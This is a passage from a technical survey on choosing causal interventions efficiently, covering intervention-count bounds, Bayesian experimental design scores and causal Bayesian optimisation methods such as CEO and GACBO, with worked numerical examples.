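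An experimenter who does not know the order may happen to keep choosing variables at its top. Each choice then directs only one target arrow, so the search takes ten interventions. Choo and Shiragur prove that in general no search method can guarantee using fewer than k times as many interventions as verification needs, where k is the size of the smallest set of variables that touches every target arrow. Intervening on that set one variable at a time always directs every target arrow, so no other search method can improve on it in the worst case.

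When the targets are all the arrows within a chosen group of variables, one search method has an overhead, relative to verifying the whole graph, that grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. However, verifying the whole graph may take many more interventions than verifying the targets.

Choosing interventions at random makes a long run of poor choices unlikely. Shiragur, Zhang and Uhler (2023), in *Meek Separators and Their Applications in Targeted Causal Discovery*, turn this into a general method. A Meek separator is a set of interventions after which, once Meek's rules are applied, each group of variables still connected by undecided arrows contains at most half of all the variables. In a clique, intervening on the variable in the middle of the causal order is enough, because it reveals the direction of every arrow between the upstream and downstream halves. An ordinary graph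 separator, which splits a graph by removing variables, would have to remove half the clique.

Shiragur and colleagues prove that a separator of one or two variables always exists. The experimenter can find these variables by random trials, in an expected number of interventions that grows with the logarithm of c, the size of the largest clique. Repeating this search determines the direction of every arrow in any chosen set, with an expected number of interventions of order log n · log c times the verification number, where n is the number of variables.

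They prove a similar logarithmic guarantee for matching averages. In the clique of 100 variables, an experimenter can pick a variable at random, keep only those upstream of it, and repeat. This finds the source in fewer than five interventions on average, although the worst case is 99.

### Counting samples instead

All these counts treat an intervention as one unit, however many measurements it takes. Eberhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are combinatorial rather than statistical, and that weighing larger samples against more experiments can be hard. If most of the cost is in the measurements, as in a clinical trial, the strategy with the fewest interventions may cost more than one with more interventions.

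A strategy with fewer interventions can need more samples. Suppose one strategy needs seven interventions, each of which moves an average by half a standard deviation. Another needs two, one that moves an average by half a standard deviation and one that moves an average by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the undisturbed average is already known, a standard 5 percent test with a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect takes about 42 samples for the larger effect and 1,050 for the smaller one. The first strategy uses about 294 samples in total, and the second about 1,090.

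An experimenter can learn the equivalence class from observational data alone and use experiments only to direct the remaining arrows. In simulations with limited data, Hauser and Bühlmann found smaller errors when they used all the data for both tasks, because an experiment also provides information about parts of the graph away from the variable it sets.

*DODO* (Gregorini, Boldrini and Valerio, 2025) fixes the number of measurements instead of the number of interventions. Its algorithm first observes the system undisturbed, then intervenes on every variable in turn and tests which averages change. It sets each variable to twice the largest average seen during observation, which makes the effects easier to detect but may not be safe in a real system. Finally, it uses partial correlations to remove indirect effects.

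In simulated linear systems, the algorithm recovered graphs more accurately than purely observational methods, except when the budget was very small. In the most difficult setting, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false arrows, was 0.25 higher than that of the best observational method. When the budget is small, intervening on every variable leaves few measurements for each intervention. For example, 1,000 measurements divided equally in a 50-variable system leave fewer than 20 per intervention.

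## Criteria for choosing the next experiment

When we count interventions, we treat the direction of an arrow as either known or unknown. An experimenter who instead assigns probabilities to graphs can score each candidate experiment by how much they expect to learn from it, run the one with the best score, update the probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeat. The right scoring rule, or acquisition function, depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The score can include anything learned about the graph, or only what is relevant to a particular effect, the choice of action or the expected outcome.

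### Learning the whole graph

Let e be an experiment, z its result and D the data so far. The expected information gain about the graph G is

I(G; z | e) = H(G | D) − E_z[H(G | D, z)]

Expected information gain is the entropy of the experimenter's current beliefs about the graph minus the average entropy after seeing the result. In *Interventions, Where and How?*, Tigas, Annadani and colleagues (2022) trace the approach to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work, and its use on causal graphs to Murphy (2001) and to Tong and Koller (2001).

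The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to compute:

I(G; z | e) = H(z | e) − E_G[H(z | G, e)]

The first term is the uncertainty about the result, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the graph were known. An experiment therefore scores well if the candidate graphs predict different results, and scores zero if its result is uncertain only because of noise. In the earlier two-variable example, setting X to 1 produces a good outcome with probability 0.8 if X causes Y and 0.5 if Y causes X. If both directions are equally likely, the outcome has an entropy of 0.93 bits, of which 0.86 would remain once the direction is known, so one trial is expected to provide only 0.07 bits of information about the direction.

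The 2001 methods handled simple cases, such as discrete variables or linear models. Later methods covered more systems but usually chose only which variable to set, and fixed it at an arbitrary value such as 0. This can waste a trial, as the earlier pair of linear models that fit the same data shows. Setting X to 2 shifts the mean of Y only if X causes Y, which reveals the causal direction, but setting X to 0 leaves the mean of Y at 0 in both models.

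Tigas and colleagues choose both the variable to intervene on and the value to set it to. For each variable, they treat the information gain as an unknown function of the value and search for its maximum with a Gaussian process and UCB. They then pick the variable with the highest maximum. The information gain covers the causal model's equations as well as its graph. In 100 simulated runs with 50 variables and nonlinear effects, this method did better than choosing variables at random and better than fixing every intervention value at 0. Fixing values at 0 did better than drawing them from the observed data. They suspect that values common in the data add little information because the model already predicts their effects well. On simulated gene networks, where a knockout fixes the value at 0, random choice remained competitive in some cases.

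### Learning one causal quantity

An experimenter who wants to know a particular effect can replace the graph in the formula with that effect. For any quantity φ that the causal model determines, the score is

I(φ; z | e) = H(φ | D) − E_z[H(φ | D, z)]

In *Active Bayesian Causal Inference*, Toth, Lorch and colleagues (2022) propose a general framework for choosing experiments by how much information they are expected to give about a quantity φ. This quantity can be the whole graph, the presence of one arrow or the distribution of an outcome under an intervention. An experiment can't give more information about φ than about the whole model, and the difference is what it would reveal about the rest of the model.

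They tested the idea on simulated systems without giving the methods the graph. The task was to predict how X₅ responds when X₃ is set to values between 2 and 5. Each run began with five passive observations, and each experiment added three samples. Over 30 runs (ten systems with three restarts each), the rule aimed at this effect predicted it significantly better than all the others, and the rule aimed at the whole model came second. When the experimenter could not set X₃ itself, the rule aimed at the effect predicted it clearly better than the others from the tenth experiment on. In a separate test with 20 variables and 15 runs, the rule aimed at the graph identified the graph fastest, so neither rule is better for every purpose.

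Zhang, Dong and Huan (2025) found a similar pattern in *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning*. In their first example, six variables have a known graph but unknown effect sizes, and the question is how setting X₃ to 10 affects X₅ and X₆. Choosing experiments for information about all the effect sizes favours interventions on X₁ and X₂, whereas choosing them for information about the question favours X₃ and X₂. The first approach gave more information about the effect sizes overall but a much worse answer to the question.

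They then tested the case where the graph was also unknown, using ten variables, nonlinear relationships and ten rounds of experiments. Targeting the effect gave more information about it, and predictions closer to the true distribution, than targeting the graph did. On networks modelled on gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli*, the two rules and random choice performed about equally at first, but the rule targeting the effect did better after the third round. Each comparison used only four random seeds, and all the systems were simulated.

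The benefit depends on how narrow the question is. *ActiveCQ* (Gao and Sejdinovic, 2025) applies the same principle to observational data, where the researcher chooses whose outcome to measure but not which treatment they get. For example, a researcher might know the age and statin dose of thousands of patients but have to pay for a test to learn each one's outcome. If the question is about older patients, testing people similar to them is most useful.

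Gao and Sejdinovic model outcomes with a Gaussian process and choose measurements using Σ, the covariance matrix of the effects of interest after the new measurements. One rule minimises det Σ, which maximises information gain, and the other minimises the sum of the variances on the diagonal of Σ. The experimenter can compute both before measuring anything, because Σ depends on whom they test but not on the results. Over 20 runs, these targeted rules did much better than general-purpose ones when the population of interest differed from the pool of available patients. For the average effect across the whole pool, all the rules that accounted for uncertainty performed about equally well.

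### Finding the best action

A decision-maker may not need an accurate estimate of any effect, only the identity of the best action, a*. The corresponding score is

I(a*; z | e) = H(a* | D) − E_z[H(a* | D, z)]

A variant replaces the best action, a*, with its expected reward. Causal Entropy Optimization, a Bayesian optimisation method for cases where the causal graph is uncertain, combines information about the optimum with information about the graph.

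Judging an experiment by how much information it gives about the best action leaves out how much the choice matters. Suppose two drugs cure 60.0 and 60.1 percent of patients, and nobody knows which is which, so there is a full bit of uncertainty about the better drug. A standard trial would need about five million patients per drug to find out, and choosing the better drug would cure one more patient in a thousand.

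Zhang, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models*, measure uncertainty by variance instead of entropy. They look for shifts that move the averages of all variables to a target, as in the earlier example of turning one cell type into another. Their systems are linear, have a known graph and start with averages of 0. The best shift for variable i is then

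aᵢ* = μᵢ* − Σ_k B_ik · μ_k*

where μᵢ* is the target average of variable i, and B_ik is the effect on it of raising its parent k by one unit. If the target average of parent k is 0, B_ik disappears from the formula. The experimenter doesn't need to know that effect, however uncertain it is.

Their rule chooses the experiment with the lowest value of

h(e) = ∫ Var(‖a − a*‖² | D, ẑ) dν(a)

where ẑ is the predicted result of e. The variance measures the remaining uncertainty about how far an intervention a is from the best one, and ν sets how much weight each intervention gets. One version weights them all equally, and another gives more weight to those near the current estimate of a*.

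In simulations with 30 variables, ten of which needed a shift, both versions got closer to the target than four alternatives: choosing at random, always trying the current best guess, reducing uncertainty about all the effect sizes, and reducing uncertainty about a* directly. The simulations covered ten systems with 20 runs each.

Zhang, Cammarata and colleagues also used Perturb-CITE-seq data, which record gene activity in individual melanoma cells after particular genes are knocked out. They selected 36 genes involved in the immune response and learned a graph over them from unperturbed cells. The task was to find the knockout that would reproduce the average state of cells without the gene CDH19. Each of 50 runs started with 100 unperturbed cells and added ten perturbed cells per step. The new rule stayed closer to the target than choosing at random or always trying the current best guess.

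This is better evidence than a simulation, because the responses came from real cells. However, the main comparison did not include a rule for learning the whole model, so the claim that targeted learning beats broad learning still rests on the simulations. The test also guaranteed that one of the available knockouts would match the target exactly, which a biologist designing a new cell type can't count on.

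### The knowledge gradient

The knowledge gradient drops entropy and scores an experiment by the improvement it is likely to bring. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, defines it by comparing the best option now with the best option after one more sample. If μ(a) is the estimated expected reward of action a, the score is

KG(e) = E_z[max_a μ(a | D, z)] − max_a μ(a | D)

This is the value of information V from Raiffa and Schlaifer, applied to the next trial. For a Gaussian process, *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) expresses the estimate for each action after the trial as the present estimate plus a known number times Z, a single standard normal random number. The experimenter can therefore average over Z instead of over every possible set of new estimates.

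Suppose one dose has a well-established mean reward of 0.6 and another has an estimated mean of 0.5. If a trial of the second dose would move its estimate up or down with a standard deviation of 0.2, the trial has a knowledge gradient of about 0.04. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the knowledge gradient would be only about 0.008, because the second dose's estimate would be much less likely to overtake the first's.

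*Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) notes that the knowledge-gradient rule is optimal, by definition, when only one measurement remains. In ranking and selection, where the experimenter tests several options and then picks one, the rule also finds the best option as the number of measurements grows without limit, but this guarantee doesn't hold for every problem.

### One case under four rules

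In the two-variable example, the probability that X causes Y is 0.9, and setting X has a cost of c = 0.1. The direction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. We now add two variables, A and B, which are linked to each other but have no effect on X or Y. Their link is equally likely to run either way, so its direction has an entropy of 1 bit. The experimenter can run only one batch of trials, which is large enough to settle whichever direction they test.

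| What the score counts | Settling A–B | Settling X–Y, c = 0.1 | Settling X–Y, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the graph | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Information about the effect of X on Y | 0 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Information about the best action | 0 | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| Expected gain per later use | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

An experimenter who maximises information about the graph would investigate A and B, even though the answer could never change what they do. The other three rules select X and Y when c = 0.1. When setting X is free, the direction no longer affects the choice, and only the rule aimed at the effect still selects X and Y.

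The last row also shows whether the experiment is worth running, which a score in bits cannot show. If running the batch means giving up the equivalent of one good outcome, it takes 100 later uses to make up for that loss.

However, a knowledge gradient computed one trial at a time would miss even this gain. A single bad outcome after setting X to 1 lowers the probability that X causes Y from 0.9 to 0.78, still far above the 1/3 needed to justify the intervention. No combination of results from three trials would change the choice either, so up to three trials have no value. Four bad outcomes in a row would change it, so a batch of four trials is worth about 0.0003 per later use.

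### Weighing regret against information

An experimenter who also cares about rewards during the experiment has to decide how much to give up for information. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose choosing actions to minimise the ratio

Δ(π)² / g(π)

where π gives the probability of playing each action, Δ(π) is the expected regret in this round and g(π) is the expected information gain about the best action. A costly action can be worthwhile if it reveals enough about which action is best. An action that reveals nothing is worthwhile only if its regret is low.

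Suppose exactly one of ten drugs works, all are equally likely to be the one, and a laboratory test can identify it, but running the test leaves one patient untreated. The test has a regret of 1 and yields 3.3 bits of information, so its ratio of squared regret to information is 0.30. Trying a drug at random has an expected regret of 0.9 and yields 0.47 bits, a ratio of 1.7. Information-directed sampling minimises this ratio, so it runs the test first and loses one cure. Trying the drugs one by one loses 4.5 cures on average. UCB would never run the test, because the test itself is known to cure nobody.

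Information-directed sampling also handles information that becomes useful only after several trials. In the example of X and Y with c = 0.1, suppose the probability that X causes Y is only 0.2. Setting X to 1 then loses an average of 0.04 per round compared with leaving it alone. A good outcome raises the probability to 0.29, which is not enough to change the choice, so the knowledge gradient of one trial is zero. An experimenter who follows the knowledge gradient and counts rewards along the way will always leave X alone and learn nothing, losing 0.2 per round if X does cause Y. Information-directed sampling sets X to 1, because leaving it alone has some regret and provides no information.

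Russo and Van Roy give this kind of failure as a reason not to rely on the knowledge gradient, which they say may choose a suboptimal action in every round, even over an infinite horizon. They acknowledge that the knowledge gradient performs well with normally distributed rewards and short horizons. With normal noise, an extreme enough result can always change the choice, so a trial's value is rarely exactly zero.

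When the probability is lower still, information-directed sampling randomises. If the probability is 0.1, the expected regret is 0.09 for setting X to 1 and 0.02 for leaving X alone, and the ratio is lowest if the experimenter sets X to 1 with probability 0.29. Russo and Van Roy designed the method for long horizons, so the 0.29 does not depend on how many rounds are left, even though the experimenter should leave X alone in the last round.

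The ratio also leads to a bound on cumulative regret. If it never exceeds Γ, a round with expected regret Δ must yield at least Δ²/Γ of information about the best action. Total information can't exceed H(a*), the entropy of the initial beliefs about which action is best. The squared regrets therefore add up to at most Γ·H(a*), and total regret over T rounds is at most of order

√(Γ · H(a*) · T)

This bound does not depend on uncertainty about the link between A and B. In their simulations of standard bandit problems, including ones with independent arms, information-directed sampling had lower regret than both UCB and Thompson sampling.

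### Planning several experiments ahead

Most of these rules are greedy, meaning that they choose each experiment as if it were the last. Suppose the best action depends only on whether two hidden switches are in the same position, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Checking one switch reveals nothing about the best action, so a greedy rule gives each check a score of zero, even though checking both would identify the best action.

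A greedy rule that seeks information about the whole system would check both switches, because each check gives one bit about their positions. More generally, Tigas and colleagues show that a greedily chosen batch gives at least 63 percent as much information about the causal model as the best batch of the same size. The switch example shows that no such guarantee holds for information about a narrower question. Targeting the decision avoids irrelevant experiments but makes planning more important.

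Zhang, Dong and Huan plan over the whole sequence. They look for a policy π, a rule that maps all results so far to the next experiment, that maximises

E[log (p(φ | h) / p(φ))]

where h is the complete record after the last experiment. An exact calculation is rarely possible, so they train a neural network on simulated experiments. In each round of training, they draw a causal system from the prior, let the network choose all the experiments, and reward it according to how well the results predict φ. Training takes place before any real experiment, and the trained network can then choose each experiment almost instantly.

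They compared the trained policy with other methods at recovering graphs of 30 variables over 15 rounds, with ten random seeds. The trained policy did best, and its lead grew over the rounds. One of the other methods, by Tigas and colleagues, plans only the next batch. But it also differs from the trained policy in how it estimates information and chooses interventions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from planning further ahead.

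### Learned design policies

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to propose interventions. The causal graph is known, and the aim is to estimate the equations. ACE does not try to raise a reward or discover the graph. At each step, the language model suggests four interventions. ACE tries each on the system, updates a copy of its estimates with the result, and scores it by

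R = ΔL + 0.1·w + 0.05·d

where ΔL is the fall in total prediction error, w favours variables that the current equations predict badly, and d favours variables and values it has rarely tried. ACE then carries out the intervention with the highest score. It trains the language model to prefer that suggestion to the one with the lowest score. Cooper and Velasquez use these comparisons because the error reductions shrink about 500-fold during training, while the ranking of the suggestions stays fairly stable.

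On five variables, ACE's median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a method that maximises expected information gain. On 30 variables, ACE's lowest error during training averaged 1.95, against about 5.8 for simple rules such as random choice. By the end of training, its error had risen to 4.13 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.61 across only three seeds. Without access to the true error, an experimenter would not know when to stop training to get the lowest error.

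The budget also excludes the four exploratory trials at each step, which matters if every trial costs money or affects a patient. This makes the learned policy hard to compare with methods whose budgets include every trial. However, the extra trials alone do not explain the result on five variables, since random suggestions with the same exploratory trials still had an error of 2.10.

ACE's strategy also shows that a general measure of error does not reflect which variable an experimenter wants to change. On the five-variable system, ACE made 99.8 percent of its interventions on X₁ and X₂, the parents of X₃. These interventions greatly improved the equation for X₃, but would be of little use to someone who wanted to raise X₅, which depends only on X₄.

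Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions*, work on a problem with a clear reward. A laboratory can test only a small part of a large pool of genetic perturbations and wants to find as many "hits" as possible, here the 5 percent with the strongest desired response. Their method, Temporal Difference Active Learning (TDAL), learns its scoring rule during the screen. The score of an untested perturbation x is

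q(x) = p(x) + f(s, x)

where p(x) is its estimated probability of being a hit, s summarises progress so far, and f is a correction that a neural network learns from earlier batches. The network learns to predict the hits in the current batch plus a share of those expected later. This share is larger if the batch changed many predictions. To get more training data, TDAL also hides the results of past batches and replays their discovery.

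Zhang, Li and colleagues replayed eight published screens with pools of 11,067 to 214,642 perturbations, using five random seeds. TDAL ranked 1.63 on average among 11 methods and came first on four screens. On a screen for genes that affect the immune signalling protein IL-2, it found 367 hits on average, compared with 254 for choosing the highest p(x). On a screen for genes that affect how leukaemia cells respond to attack by natural killer cells, it found 12.5 percent of the hits, compared with 11.7 percent for random choice. Across the screens, active methods tended to gain more when hits had similar biological features, since one hit then helps to locate others.

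Most of the improvement came from learning from hits in the current batch. On the IL-2 screen, a version that learned only from those hits found 361, compared with 367 when later hits also counted. Giving later hits full weight reduced the total to 320, probably because errors in predicting them had too much influence. TDAL needs interventional data to find good perturbations, but it does not need a causal graph of how the genes affect one another.

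### Wrong beliefs and costly trials

Most scores in this section average over the experimenter's beliefs, so a confident mistake can make a valuable experiment seem not worth running. Suppose an experimenter gives only a 1 percent chance to X causing Y, with c = 0.1. Learning the direction then has an expected gain of 0.002 good outcomes per later use, or 1 over 500 uses, so a test that sacrifices the equivalent of 2 good outcomes seems unjustified. If X does cause Y, skipping the test loses 100 good outcomes over those 500 uses.

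If a possibility is given zero probability, the chance of detecting it adds nothing to an experiment's score. Toth and colleagues, Tigas and colleagues, and Zhang, Dong and Huan all assume causal sufficiency, meaning no latent confounders, so their rules do not favour experiments that could detect one. This does not always lead to a bad choice of action. If a hidden cause produces the whole correlation between X and Y, setting X will leave Y unchanged. An experimenter who considers only the two causal directions will wrongly conclude that Y causes X, but will still be right to stop setting X. A policy trained on simulations has the same weakness. Zhang, Dong and Huan report that performance degraded gradually under moderate errors in the prior, but they list a large mismatch between the prior and the real system as a limitation.

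Even with a sensible prior, the experimenter usually has to approximate the score. To estimate H(z | e), many methods average the probability of a result over a sample of possible models. If the sample is small, it may contain no model that predicts the result well. The result then looks too surprising, and the experiment too informative. Choosing the highest score makes this worse, because it favours experiments whose scores are too high by chance. Toth and colleagues warn that their estimates take a lot of computation and can be biased when computing power is limited.

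Simplified beliefs about graphs cause a different error. When the goal is to learn the graph, Zhang, Dong and Huan give each possible arrow its own probability and treat the arrows as independent. If exactly one of A → B and B → A exists and each is equally likely, the correct beliefs have an entropy of 1 bit. The approximation has an entropy of 2 bits, because it puts a quarter of the probability on both arrows existing and another quarter on neither.

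Information gain also doesn't measure what happens to the people or equipment in the trial. Extreme settings often reveal the most, since a large change is easier to distinguish from noise. Zhang, Cammarata and colleagues find that larger interventions reduce uncertainty more in their linear systems, and fix the size of the intervention in advance. Tigas and colleagues limit the search to a set range, and give safe drug doses as an example. In both cases the limit has to come from outside the scoring rule.

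Raiffa and Schlaifer account for harm by subtracting a trial's expected cost from its expected benefit, and information-directed sampling accounts for it through regret. Both use averages, so a rare large loss can count the same as a small certain one. A trial that always loses 0.01 has the same expected regret as one that loses 10 once in a thousand times and otherwise loses nothing. If the two are equally informative, information-directed sampling rates them equally. An experimenter who can't accept a loss of 10 has to rule out the second trial before scoring the rest.

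## Bayesian optimisation with an uncertain causal graph

The bandit methods described so far choose from a finite list of arms. Bayesian optimisation is a standard approach when trials are expensive and an intervention, such as a dose, can take any value in a range. Causal versions use a graph to choose which variables to set, and some also try to learn the graph while optimising.

### Model, score, intervene, update

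Bayesian optimisation repeats four steps:

1. Fit a model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far.
2. Score the candidate values with an acquisition function.
3. Carry out the intervention with the highest score and measure the reward.
4. Add the result to the data and start again.

A common score is expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[max(g(x) − y⁺, 0)]

Here g(x) is the unknown expected reward from setting x, and y⁺ is the best result so far. Suppose y⁺ is 1.0. A dose with a predicted reward of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected improvement of 0.10. A dose with a predicted reward of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.15, so the experimenter tries it next, although its reward will probably be below 1.0.

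In its ordinary form, the method sets every controllable variable in each trial and models only how the reward depends on those settings. It makes no use of a causal graph. (Many of the experiments below try to lower an outcome instead of raising it, which changes only the signs in the formulas.)

### Using a known graph

Aglietti and colleagues introduced causal Bayesian optimisation in 2020 for systems whose causal graph is known. According to Huang and colleagues, the method considers only the possibly optimal sets of variables and fits a separate Gaussian process to each.

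It also uses observational records to form a first guess about each effect. If the effect of setting the variables in set s is identifiable, the prior mean at x is the estimate of E[Y | do(X_s = x)] from the records. The kernel is

k_s(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²) + σ̂_s(x) · σ̂_s(x′)

where ℓ controls how smooth the effect is and σ̂_s(x) is the uncertainty of the estimate at x. The model therefore starts out more confident where the records are more informative. If the effect isn't identifiable, the method can start from an uninformative prior.

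To choose between sets, the method divides expected improvement by the cost of the intervention. If the second dose above costs twice as much as the first, its score falls to 0.08 per unit of cost, and the experimenter tries the first dose instead. The experimenter can also spend part of the budget on more observations. In the version that Hammar and Dhir tested, the timing of these observations is random, and their stopping rule replaces that random choice.

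A wrong graph can therefore mislead the method twice, through the list of sets and through the prior.

### Averaging over candidate graphs

Branchini, Aglietti and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Entropy Optimization*, consider a doctor choosing doses of statins and aspirin to lower a patient's prostate-specific antigen. The doctor may know how age, weight and cancer are related but not how the drugs affect cancer or the antigen. Their method, CEO, starts from a list of graphs the doctor considers possible and gives each the same probability.

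For each graph, CEO models every variable as a smooth function of its parents plus normal noise. The probability of the data under a graph is a product of terms, one for each variable, that measure how well its parents predict it. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior P(G | D). Let m_G(x) and v_G(x) be the estimated effect of an intervention under graph G and the variance of that estimate. CEO combines the graphs as follows:

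m(x) = Σ_G P(G | D) · m_G(x)

v(x) = Σ_G P(G | D) · v_G(x) + Σ_G P(G | D) · [m_G(x) − m(x)]²

The last term measures the disagreement between graphs. Suppose one graph predicts an effect of 2 and another predicts 0, each with variance 0.25. If the graphs are equally likely, the combined prediction is 1 with variance 1.25. If the first graph has probability 0.9, the combined prediction is 1.8 with variance 0.61. The combined prediction becomes the prior mean of the Gaussian process for that set of variables, and the combined variance is added to its prior variance.

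CEO then chooses the intervention with the highest value of

α(e) = I((y*, G); z | D, e) / cost(e)

where e is the intervention, z is its result and y* is the best achievable expected reward. The numerator is the expected fall in the joint entropy of y* and the graph.

CEO has no fixed point at which it stops learning the graph. As one graph comes to dominate the posterior, less is left to learn about the graph, and the score depends almost entirely on information about y*. The same happens if the remaining graphs predict nearly the same results, because no experiment can then reveal much about which is true.

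Branchini and colleagues say that CEO learns the graph only to the extent that this helps optimisation. The formula doesn't guarantee this. By the chain rule for information,

I((y*, G); z) = I(y*; z) + I(G; z | y*)

so an experiment scores points for revealing the graph even if the answer has no bearing on the best action. Take the earlier case in which the link between A and B has no effect on the reward. Settling its direction would score 1 bit, while settling the direction between X and Y would score 0.47 bits, because that direction also determines y*. At equal cost, CEO's score would favour the irrelevant link. A short list of graphs that differ only near the reward avoids this problem, but then the doctor has already decided which parts of the graph matter.

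Graphs such as X → Z → Y and X ← Z → Y predict the same effect on Y for every setting of Z. Branchini and colleagues use a case like this to argue against finding the true graph before optimising.

CEO assumes hard interventions, continuous variables and no latent confounders, and its list of graphs must include the true one. If it doesn't, the posterior may concentrate on a wrong graph. Listing every graph is possible for three variables but not for ten. The score also takes a lot of computation because the distribution of y* has no closed form. CEO approximates this distribution by combining the distributions of the best reward for each set of variables, and simulates the possible results of each candidate intervention.

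### Joint learning against learning the graph first

Branchini and colleagues compared CEO with the known-graph method, which they ran separately with the true graph and with each wrong graph. Each of 12 runs began with 200 observations and two interventional samples. They measured performance with GAP, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the improvement is larger and when it is found earlier.

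| Task | CEO | True graph given | Wrong graph given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable chain | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Prostate-specific antigen | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| HIV viral load | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HIV viral load, ten variables | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

CEO beat the method that was given the true graph on three of the four tasks, so better knowledge of the graph can't explain all of its advantage. In the antigen and viral-load tasks, the posterior settled on a graph immediately or after one or two interventions. Branchini and colleagues attribute the viral-load results partly to noisy outcomes and several local optima, which make expected improvement less reliable. These comparisons therefore test the acquisition function as much as the handling of graph uncertainty.

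CEO was also compared with a method that first chooses interventions to learn the graph. Once one graph has a probability above 90 percent, this method switches to the known-graph method and keeps the data it has collected. It did much worse than CEO on the three-variable chain, because one wrong graph was so hard to tell from the true one that no graph ever passed 90 percent and the method never began to optimise.

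This shows that insisting on a confident answer about the graph can use up the whole budget. A limit on the number of discovery trials would have let this method move on to optimisation, so the result doesn't show that every graph-first method fails. The other tasks provide no further evidence, because the graph was clear almost from the start and the graph-first method became the known-graph method.

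### Acting on the most favourable plausible model

*Graph Agnostic Causal Bayesian Optimisation* (Mukherjee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents GACBO, a method designed to keep cumulative regret low that handles both hard and soft interventions. It starts with equal probability on all acyclic graphs and models each variable's equation with a Gaussian process for each possible set of parents.

A function fᵢ for variable i is plausible if it stays within

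|fᵢ − mᵢ| ≤ β · √vᵢ

where mᵢ and vᵢ are the mean and variance averaged over graphs, as in CEO, and β sets the width of the margin. A graph stays in the plausible set if every variable has at least one plausible function of its parents in that graph. The next action is

aₜ = argmax_a max_G max_f E[Y | f, G, a]

where G ranges over the plausible graphs and f over their plausible functions. This is UCB with the graph included in the uncertainty.

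Suppose two causal graphs of a greenhouse remain plausible. Under the first, heating could raise the yield to at most 9 and adding nitrogen could raise it to at most 6. Under the second, the limits are 4 for heating and 7 for nitrogen. The grower tries heating first because 9 is the highest limit. If the yield stays near 4, the data will eventually rule out the first graph, and the grower will switch to nitrogen. If heating had the highest limit under both graphs, the grower would keep heating and might never learn which graph is true. Once all the remaining graphs lead to the same action, the grower no longer needs to know which one is correct.

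Like ordinary UCB, this rule never chooses an action just to gain information. Huang and colleagues also warn that it can waste early trials on interventions that look good only under graphs the data have not yet ruled out.

GACBO's implementation samples graphs instead of checking every one. It works backwards from the reward, choosing parents for each variable with probabilities that reflect how well they explain the data. Working backwards avoids modelling variables that aren't upstream of the reward, but sampling may miss the true graph. The method also assumes smooth functions, no latent confounders and measurements of every variable after each trial. Mukherjee and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis to future work, so the method has no proven regret bound.

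GACBO was tested on four simulated problems and the viral-load task, with five random seeds each. The main comparison was with a known-graph method that also models every variable's equation. GACBO's average reward was lower at first but came close to that method's after about 100 rounds. When trials are expensive, an experimenter may not be able to run that many.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that learning the graph first is suboptimal, because an informative intervention may have a low reward and do nothing to improve later choices. Their experiments did not include a graph-first method. The tasks with hard interventions also had no non-causal baseline, so those results can't show whether learning the graph was better than ignoring it.

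### Learning only the reward's parents

*Causal Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Causal Graphs* (Durand, Annadani and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the problem by learning only which variables directly cause the reward. With ten variables including the reward, there are 512 possible sets of direct causes, compared with about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs.

Their method gives each candidate set s a probability and updates it after every trial:

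P(s | x, y) ∝ P(s) · ∫ P(y | x_s, θ) · P(θ | s) dθ

Here x_s are the values of the variables in s, y is the reward, and θ describes how the variables in s affect it. The integral is the probability of the reward under s, calculated before the reward is observed. In a linear system with normal noise, the integral has a closed form because y is normal with mean μᵀx_s and variance σ² + x_sᵀΣx_s, where μ and Σ are the current mean and covariance of θ and σ² is the noise variance.

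Suppose either A or B is the only parent, with equal probability, and each unit of the true parent adds 2 to the reward. The experimenter sets A to 1 in a trial where B happens to be 0. The predicted reward is 2 if A is the parent and 0 if B is. With a predictive standard deviation of 1, a reward of 1.8 is about five times as likely if A is the parent, so the probability that A is the parent rises from 0.5 to 0.83. For nonlinear effects, the method does the same calculation with random cosine functions of the variables.

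For each intervention, the method averages the predictions from the possible parent sets and adds the disagreement between them to the variance. In most of the experiments it chooses interventions by expected improvement, so it learns about the parents only as a by-product of looking for a better reward. After each update, it considers only interventions on sets that still have some probability of being the parents.

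This works only if the reward has no effect on the other variables, shares no latent confounder with them, and has parents that the experimenter can set. These strong assumptions settle in advance whether X causes Y or Y causes X, and they rule out the exclusive-or example, where setting the reward's parent is a mistake. But unlike CEO and GACBO, the method allows latent confounders and even cycles among the other variables.

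With 100 variables there are about 6 × 10²⁹ possible sets of parents. Durand and colleagues reduce this number by running a feature-selection method on many random resamples of the observational data. A set's initial probability is the share of resamples in which the method selects it. A set that is never selected starts at zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise that probability, so if every resample misses an important parent, further trials won't recover it. Including an extra variable by mistake is less harmful, because setting it too takes extra resources but doesn't lower the best achievable reward.

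In simulated nonlinear systems of 10 to 100 variables, the method reached the same best value within 50 trials as the known-graph method given the correct graph. Its average outcomes were better than those from choosing interventions at random or using a wrong graph. It also matched the known-graph method on two ten-gene networks based on *E. coli*. Each test used ten random starting datasets.

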